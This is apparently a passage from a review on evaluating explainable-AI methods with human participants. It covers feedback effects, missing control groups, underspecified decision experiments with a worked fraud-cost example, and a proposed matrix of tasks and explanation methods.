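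Most of these experiments may also have lacked the feedback that workers often get. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis and found only ten that told participants during the main task how well they were doing. Explanations were associated with combinations that beat both the people and the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and with combinations that fell short when they didn't. People may need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice.

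If that is right, a typical online experiment underestimates how much explanations help in a job with quick feedback, such as reviewing orders, but its estimate may be about right for a job where people discover mistakes years later. However, only four of the ten studies in this reanalysis included explanations, and none varied feedback and explanations together. The experiment on insulin decisions gave people feedback while they learned, and explanations still did not significantly improve their decisions.

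### How often researchers test explanations on people

These meta-analyses draw on a small part of the field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimate that well over 99% of papers on explainable AI offer no evidence from people. Some of those papers make only technical claims and don't need such evidence.

Papers that do involve people often lack a control group. Haag's search found 235 papers that covered the relevant types of explanation, described an experiment and measured how well people performed. Haag excluded 82 of them because they had no control group. Such studies measure performance but can't show how much the explanations changed it, so they provide no effect to carry over to another setting.

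Berman and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluated tools for responsible AI development in small, qualitative laboratory studies. They point out that education has dealt with this problem better. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges studies of teaching methods by a common standard and collects the results so schools can look up what has worked elsewhere.

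### When participants don't know what problem they are solving

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that even within a single well-controlled experiment, a researcher can't blame poor decisions on bias unless participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know which choices they have, what each choice gains or loses them in each situation, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. Most of the studies of AI-assisted decisions that they examined did not provide all this.

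The costs used for the fraud analysts show why it matters. Blocking a legitimate order cost the merchant 0.8 per dollar and approving a fraudulent one cost 3. If *p* is the probability of fraud, blocking is better when

3 × *p* > 0.8 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 21%. If both mistakes cost the same, blocking is better only above 50%. An order with a 30% risk of fraud is therefore one to block in the first case and one to approve in the second.

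Suppose a researcher asks lay people to judge such orders without telling them the costs, and scores the share of correct answers. If an explanation makes people more cautious, they will block more of the orders with a 30% risk and their accuracy will fall. The researcher will report that the explanation did harm, although it would have saved this merchant money. Other participants may have guessed that approving a fraudulent order is the worse mistake and acted sensibly on that guess, but the researcher can't tell them apart from people who reasoned badly.

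Doctors can judge from years of experience how serious each mistake would be, but lay participants can't. Giving lay participants this information is a rough substitute for that experience, although it could make a test less realistic because real work often leaves it unstated. Stating it also lets readers check whether the problem in the test resembles the one at work, which is impossible if each participant was solving a different problem.

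### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a measure in each cell of how well people do that task with that method. One cell might record how much a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

A computer could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern in the cells, much as film recommendation systems do with viewers and films:

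performance of method *j* on task *i* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢₖ × *v*ⱼₖ

Here *u*ᵢₖ is how much task *i* depends on factor *k*, and *v*ⱼₖ is how well method *j* provides it. Suppose there are two factors, speed and detail. A heatmap scores 5 for speed and 1 for detail, and a long text scores 1 and 5. A decision at a patient's bedside has a weight of 2 for speed and 0 for detail, so the predicted gain is 10 points with the heatmap (2 × 5 + 0 × 1) and 2 with the text (2 × 1 + 0 × 5). For a scientist's task with weights of 0 and 2, the predictions are reversed. Researchers could test a few methods on a new task, use the results to estimate the task's weights, and then predict how the other methods would do.

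The computer would not label the factors. Researchers would have to guess what the similar tasks have in common and then test the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several candidates:

- how much time the user has
- how much the user knows about the subject
- whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model
- which part of the problem the designers could not fully specify, and how badly

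On this view, preventing medical errors at the bedside may resemble moderating posts on social media, because both require a quick decision about a single case. A biologist who studies a large dataset for days may need a different kind of explanation. A researcher could easily test whether time matters by varying the time limit in an invented task and checking whether the ranking of explanations changes.

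The matrix would be extremely expensive to fill, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. A matrix of 20 tasks and 10 methods has 200 cells. Some can stay empty, but the rest must be precise enough to show differences between methods. By the formula for sample size, detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations takes about 16 / 0.09² ≈ 2,000 people per group, while the experiment with radiologists had 113 people in total. If the cells are much noisier than the differences between them, the factors the computer finds will reflect noise.

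Researchers have made at most a rough start on tabulating results by task and type of explanation. Haag's dataset covers many tasks and three types of explanation, but the type did not significantly account for differences in performance. Either the types perform similarly on average, or "feature importance" and "examples" are too broad to serve as columns. AutoAnalysis records the task, the participants and the way people worked with the AI for each result, and it is updated automatically as new papers appear. But it mainly compares having AI with not having it, so it can't fill a column for each explanation method. Simulated users and language models could fill cells cheaply, but they are least reliable when two explanations are almost equally good, and the average effects suggest that this is common.

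Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, treat the choice of evaluation method as a trade-off between realism and cost, and recommend using a variety of methods. They write mainly about evaluating language models, but the same applies to explanations. The reweighting example suggests that realism is worth its cost in the conditions that change the effect, and it need not involve a full trial. A researcher could spend a few days in a clinic with a stopwatch to learn how often doctors have time to read an explanation, and then use the same time limits in an online test with participants who are not doctors.
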